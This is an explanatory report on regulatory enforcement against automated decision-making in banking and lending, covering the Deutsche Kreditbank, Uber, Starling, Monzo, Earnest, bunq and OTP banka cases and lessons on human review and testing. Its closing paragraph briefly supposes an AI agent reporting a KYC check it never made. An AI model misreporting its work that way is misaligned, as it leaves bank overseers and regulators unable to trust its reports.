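With enough effort, a bank can establish the answers to some KYC questions. It can ask the issuing country whether a passport is genuine, obtain the documents that show who owns Costa's holding company, and usually settle whether he is the man on the sanctions list. Random holdouts could measure the AI's errors on all of these. But for the final judgment that a customer's money is probably clean, the bank's best comparison is usually an experienced analyst's opinion, so a holdout would show only how often the AI agrees with the analyst.

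## Enforcement cases: where the boundary failed

Regulators' notices and court judgments partly make up for the lack of field studies of KYC, because they describe what a firm's software and staff did with real customers. In the best-documented cases, the main problem was that risky files reached a reviewer too late or not at all.

### Card refusals without reasons

In *Computer sagt Nein* ("Computer says no", 2023), Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI) announced a €300,000 fine on a bank that had automatically refused a credit card application. The authority did not name the bank, but Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies it as Deutsche Kreditbank.

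The customer, who had a high income and a good credit history, doubted the refusal and asked for the reasons. According to *Privacy in the Banking Sector* (2023), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, the bank replied with only generic information about credit scoring. The customer could not tell whether the bank had misread the income, confused the customer with someone else or applied an unrelated rule.

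Two years later, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 in a similar case. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the authority's interim report, the company automatically refused card applications from several customers with good credit and did not adequately explain the refusals when asked. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process.

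In both cases, the authority objected that the applicants couldn't find out why they had been refused. Neither authority announced that the refusals themselves were wrong, and a lender can have a sound reason to refuse somebody with a high income, such as large debts elsewhere. These cases are therefore weak evidence that a person should approve every refusal in advance, but much better evidence that a bank should store the actual reasons for each refusal and have someone available who can explain and reconsider it. Enforcement Tracker lists the GDPR's rule on human intervention among the provisions in the Berlin case, so an explanation alone might not have been enough.

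Both cases came to light because customers had reason to think their credit was good. An applicant with a patchy credit record who got the same generic reply might have assumed the bank was right.

### Two cases against Uber

The two Uber cases concern drivers, not bank customers, but they test the same GDPR rule on automated decisions. In the first, the Amsterdam appeal court ruled in 2023 that Uber's human review of suspected fraud had been little more than symbolic.

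WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, says the court could not identify any driver whom Uber's risk team in Kraków had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to close the account permanently. Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers, notes that the lower court had reached the opposite conclusion about the team's human review. This disagreement suggests that much depends on the evidence a firm can produce.

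A bank facing the same challenge would want records of what its analysts opened, whom they contacted and how often they kept an account open.

In the second, much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The AP found no review at all, rather than nominal review. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French authority that worked with the AP, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

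EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms the fine and its grounds. (The EDPB is the body in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate.) Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers when it suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it permanently closed their accounts. The Dutch DPA also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the practices.

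Uber disputes part of this. According to *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an analysis by the compliance vendor Kaamel, Uber says that a person reviewed every permanent closure, that the fraud blocks were generally brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The AP had not published its full decision when Kaamel wrote, so outsiders could not yet see how it had established that no person was involved.

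If the AP's view is upheld on appeal, it will matter most for temporary blocks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said a person should have looked at these decisions first. Letting people appeal afterwards can repair some of the damage, but the original decision is still automated.

If a bank's software freezes a sole trader's account on a Friday evening and an analyst lifts the freeze on Monday, the analyst has made the final decision, but the trader has still spent the weekend unable to buy materials or pay a helper. The bank has a better reason than Uber for acting first, since stolen money can leave an account within minutes, and the law may authorise or even require the freeze. But the longer the freeze goes without review, the more it resembles a decision that the software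 made alone.

### Starling's 39 names

Starling is a British bank that serves customers through a phone app and has no branches. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it almost £29 million in September 2024. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes two failures, one in Starling's sanctions screening and one in a restriction on new accounts.

Starling's software was supposed to check every customer against the UK's sanctions list. From July 2017 to January 2023, a wrong setting limited the check to listed people with UK citizenship or residence, who were 39 of the 3,088 on the list. The software would have missed a sanctioned customer who lived abroad and had no UK citizenship. Starling also ran the check only after taking on a customer, and then every 14 days.

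At least one person under sanctions opened an account. After correcting the setting, Starling checked its 3.5 million active customers again and got about 48,000 alerts, or roughly 14 for every 1,000 customers. Most were probably false, as is usual with name searches, but analysts can review only the alerts that the software raises.

Starling's software raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers in the seven months before the discovery. At a bank with millions of customers, that should have worried somebody within weeks. Starling had no regular figures on alert volumes, no method for testing the software and no record that anyone had tested it.

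Starling's risk decisions contributed to the failure as well as its software. In March 2021 the FCA told Starling that it was screening customers only against sanctioned people with known UK links. Starling had accepted, with little explanation, the risk that a sanctioned person might move to the UK without the authorities knowing. It also rated its sanctions risk as low.

### A restriction the engineers did not know about

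The second failure concerns human approval more directly. In September 2021, at the FCA's request, Starling agreed not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls. It then added checks that look sensible on paper:

- Identity documents from certain countries sent the file to a manual queue.
- Senior management and the officer responsible for reporting money laundering had to approve politically exposed persons, their relatives and their close associates.
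- Senior management and compliance staff had to approve anyone with adverse news.

Starling nevertheless opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 high-risk customers in breach of the restriction. An outside consultancy found that the engineering teams, who had to build the restriction into the bank's systems, did not know it existed. Senior managers had different ideas about who was responsible for it, and the internal auditors learned of it only in late 2022. Some reports to managers dealt with how to get the restriction reduced or removed, when they should have shown whether it was working.

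Starling had an automated check that should have stopped customers it had removed over financial crime concerns from opening new accounts. The check failed to update, and 294 of these customers opened new accounts, including 161 who had been the subject of a suspicious activity report. A sign-off rule does not protect against such customers if the software treats their applications as ordinary.

Starling repaired that check within a day, but the wider problem took much longer to fix. Starling began daily testing in January 2023, and by the end of May it had automated controls that looked for breaches every day. In April 2024 it reported its first month without a breach. Much of the remedy was therefore more automation, with software checking the results of other software. Starling also hired more compliance staff, began screening customers daily and paid outsiders to test the screening.

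The notice also gives a rare figure for what a bank earns from accepting a customer. The FCA calculated that Starling earned £900,000 from the customers it should have turned away, or about £18 each. The fine comes to about £590 for each of them, though it also covers the sanctions failures. Neither figure measures the harm that money laundering does to others, and a bank cannot assume that a regulator will discover every breach. But the figures show that a bank could badly underestimate the cost of a false clearance if it set that cost equal to the revenue from one more customer.

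### Monzo's customers who did not have to wait

In July 2025 the FCA fined Monzo, another app-based bank, £21.1 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), Monzo's policy was to serve only customers based in the UK, but for most of the period from October 2018 to August 2020 it did not verify the addresses of certain personal customers. Some gave PO boxes, foreign addresses with UK postcodes or well-known London landmarks as their addresses.

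Monzo also failed to find out what new customers wanted the account for. At times it reviewed adverse news about a customer only if another risk factor was present. Its procedures for business customers did not include verifying every beneficial owner, so a file like Alder's could have been approved with the two local owners verified and Costa unverified.

Monzo did review politically exposed persons, but too late. Customers could open accounts and make transactions while the bank was still flagging and assessing possible cases, and the assessments were constantly behind schedule. A review before the account opened might have worked as an approval, but this one checked accounts already in use, so each day of backlog gave a risky customer another day to move money.

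The FCA had warned Monzo about something similar in December 2017, when it reported evidence that customers could transact before the bank had finished its due diligence. Monzo replied the following month that it always completed these checks first. The later findings are a good reason for a supervisor to ask for a demonstration on a test file as well as a description of the process.

The FCA found that Monzo had wrongly assumed that monitoring transactions would make up for the information it didn't collect at onboarding. To recognise an unusual payment, a bank needs some idea of what is usual for that customer. A transfer of 20,000 from abroad might be routine for a company that exports kitchens but very odd for a student.

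Like Starling, Monzo then had to stop accepting high-risk customers and failed to do so. Between August 2020 and June 2022, it opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the restriction, 26,325 of them for high-risk customers. In a separate set of 167,444 accounts, it sometimes failed to apply some of the controls or applied them to incorrect information. A rule that checks the country of residence, for example, is useless if the recorded country is wrong. Monzo estimated that these failures may have let in another 34,262 high-risk customers.

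### Earnest: discretion without rules

Adding human judgment to a model can create problems too. In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts. The state's attorney general alleged that the company had not tested its underwriting models for discriminatory effects, and that people had used discretion in lending without adequate rules. The settlement requires written policies, testing for unfair results and internal oversight of the models. No court ruled on the allegations.

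Underwriters' discretion can get into a model through its training data. Suppose underwriters approve 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, although both groups would repay equally often. A model trained to imitate those decisions will learn the gap. It will still score well if the lender tests it by measuring how often it agrees with the underwriters.

Discretion helped the suppliers in the trade-credit experiment, but it came with an instruction to use it when they had private information about a customer. Earnest allegedly lacked this kind of rule.

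### bunq and OTP banka

Regulators sometimes ask for more than the law requires. In October 2022 the Dutch appeals tribunal for business regulation decided a dispute between bunq, an online bank, and the Dutch central bank. bunq inferred the purpose of each new customer's account from data instead of asking the customer, and the central bank considered this insufficient.

The tribunal ruled for bunq on this point because the law required the bank to understand the purpose of the customer relationship but did not prescribe how, and the central bank had not shown that bunq's method fell short. The tribunal agreed with the central bank on other matters, including some of bunq's checks on politically exposed customers. The judgment therefore lets a bank choose a data-driven method, but it doesn't approve whatever the method produces. The tribunal also applied the Dutch law of the time, not the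 EU regulation that takes over in July 2027.

bunq and Monzo both relied on data in place of some of the questions that a traditional bank asks. The difference in outcome probably owes a lot to the evidence. The FCA could point to implausible addresses and customers about whom Monzo knew too little, while the Dutch central bank could not show that a questionnaire would have told bunq more. A bank that wants to drop a question could first ask it of a random sample of customers and compare their answers with what its software infers.

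*LH v OTP banka* concerns a different limit on banks, namely whether a bank may refuse someone an account because of a sanctions match. A "match" can mean at least three things. The applicant may be on a list that binds the bank, may only share a name with someone on that list, or may be on another country's list that has no direct legal force where the bank operates.

Screening software can raise the same alert in all three situations, but the law may treat them very differently. People who live legally in the EU generally have a right to a basic payment account, which a bank may refuse only on limited grounds. If Costa applied for a personal account and the bank's software refused every applicant with an alert, it could reject him because his name matched a stranger's.

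### Recurring failures and missing cases

The British banks' failures grew with their customer numbers. Starling had about 43,000 customers in 2017 and 3.6 million in 2023. At 14 alerts per 1,000 customers, a full check would have produced about 600 alerts in 2017 and about 50,000 in 2023. A team that could read every alert in 2017 would have had to grow more than 80-fold by 2023, unless the bank improved its screening. Starling's practice of screening every 14 days was left over from its early years. A bank that sets its boundary while it is small should therefore decide in advance at what volume to reconsider that boundary.

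Simple tests could have exposed several of these failures. If someone at Starling had entered a fictitious applicant with the details of a foreigner on the sanctions list, the lack of an alert would have revealed the wrong setting, perhaps in its first week. The same method works for a restriction on high-risk customers. It works less well for the German card refusals, where someone would also have had to request an explanation and judge whether it made sense.

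These cases are weak evidence of how often automation fails, because authorities publish notices when something has gone wrong, not when a bank has processed applications properly. Suppose 100 banks open accounts automatically and 10 do so by hand, and regulators fine a tenth of each group. The public record would show ten failures of automation and one of human work, although the two methods were equally reliable.

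Fines are also rare. According to statistics cited by PPC Land, the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, on the city of Berlin's website, reports that the Berlin authority imposed €549,410 in fines in 2023. The fine for the refused card made up more than half of that total. Many similar refusals may have gone unnoticed.

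The FCA's 2021 review covered six new banks, including app-based ones, with more than 8 million customers in total. It is a somewhat better sample than the published cases because the FCA did not pick only banks it went on to fine. The FCA praised innovative ways of verifying identity quickly, but found that most of the banks did not ask about income and occupation, and that some gave inconsistent or inadequate reasons for dismissing alerts. Poor handling of alerts can be the fault of staff as much as software. It rarely appears in the published cases, perhaps because a missing alert is easier to prove than a careless reading of one.

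The size of a fine is a poor measure of how badly a firm behaved. Uber's fine is about 2,750 times the one in Berlin, largely because regulators consider worldwide turnover, which for Uber was about €44.5 billion in 2025. Announced fines may also be reduced or annulled. PPC Land reports a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced up to then. The findings against Starling and Monzo are firmer because both banks agreed to settle and received a 30% discount.

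Most of the cases also involve fixed rules, settings and scores, and none involves an AI agent that reads a whole customer file. An agent might notice that a London landmark is an odd home address, which Monzo's process did not. It could also report a check it never made, and these cases provide no evidence about that kind of failure. But a better model won't help if the bank connects its agent to a list of 39 names and leaves out the other 3,049.
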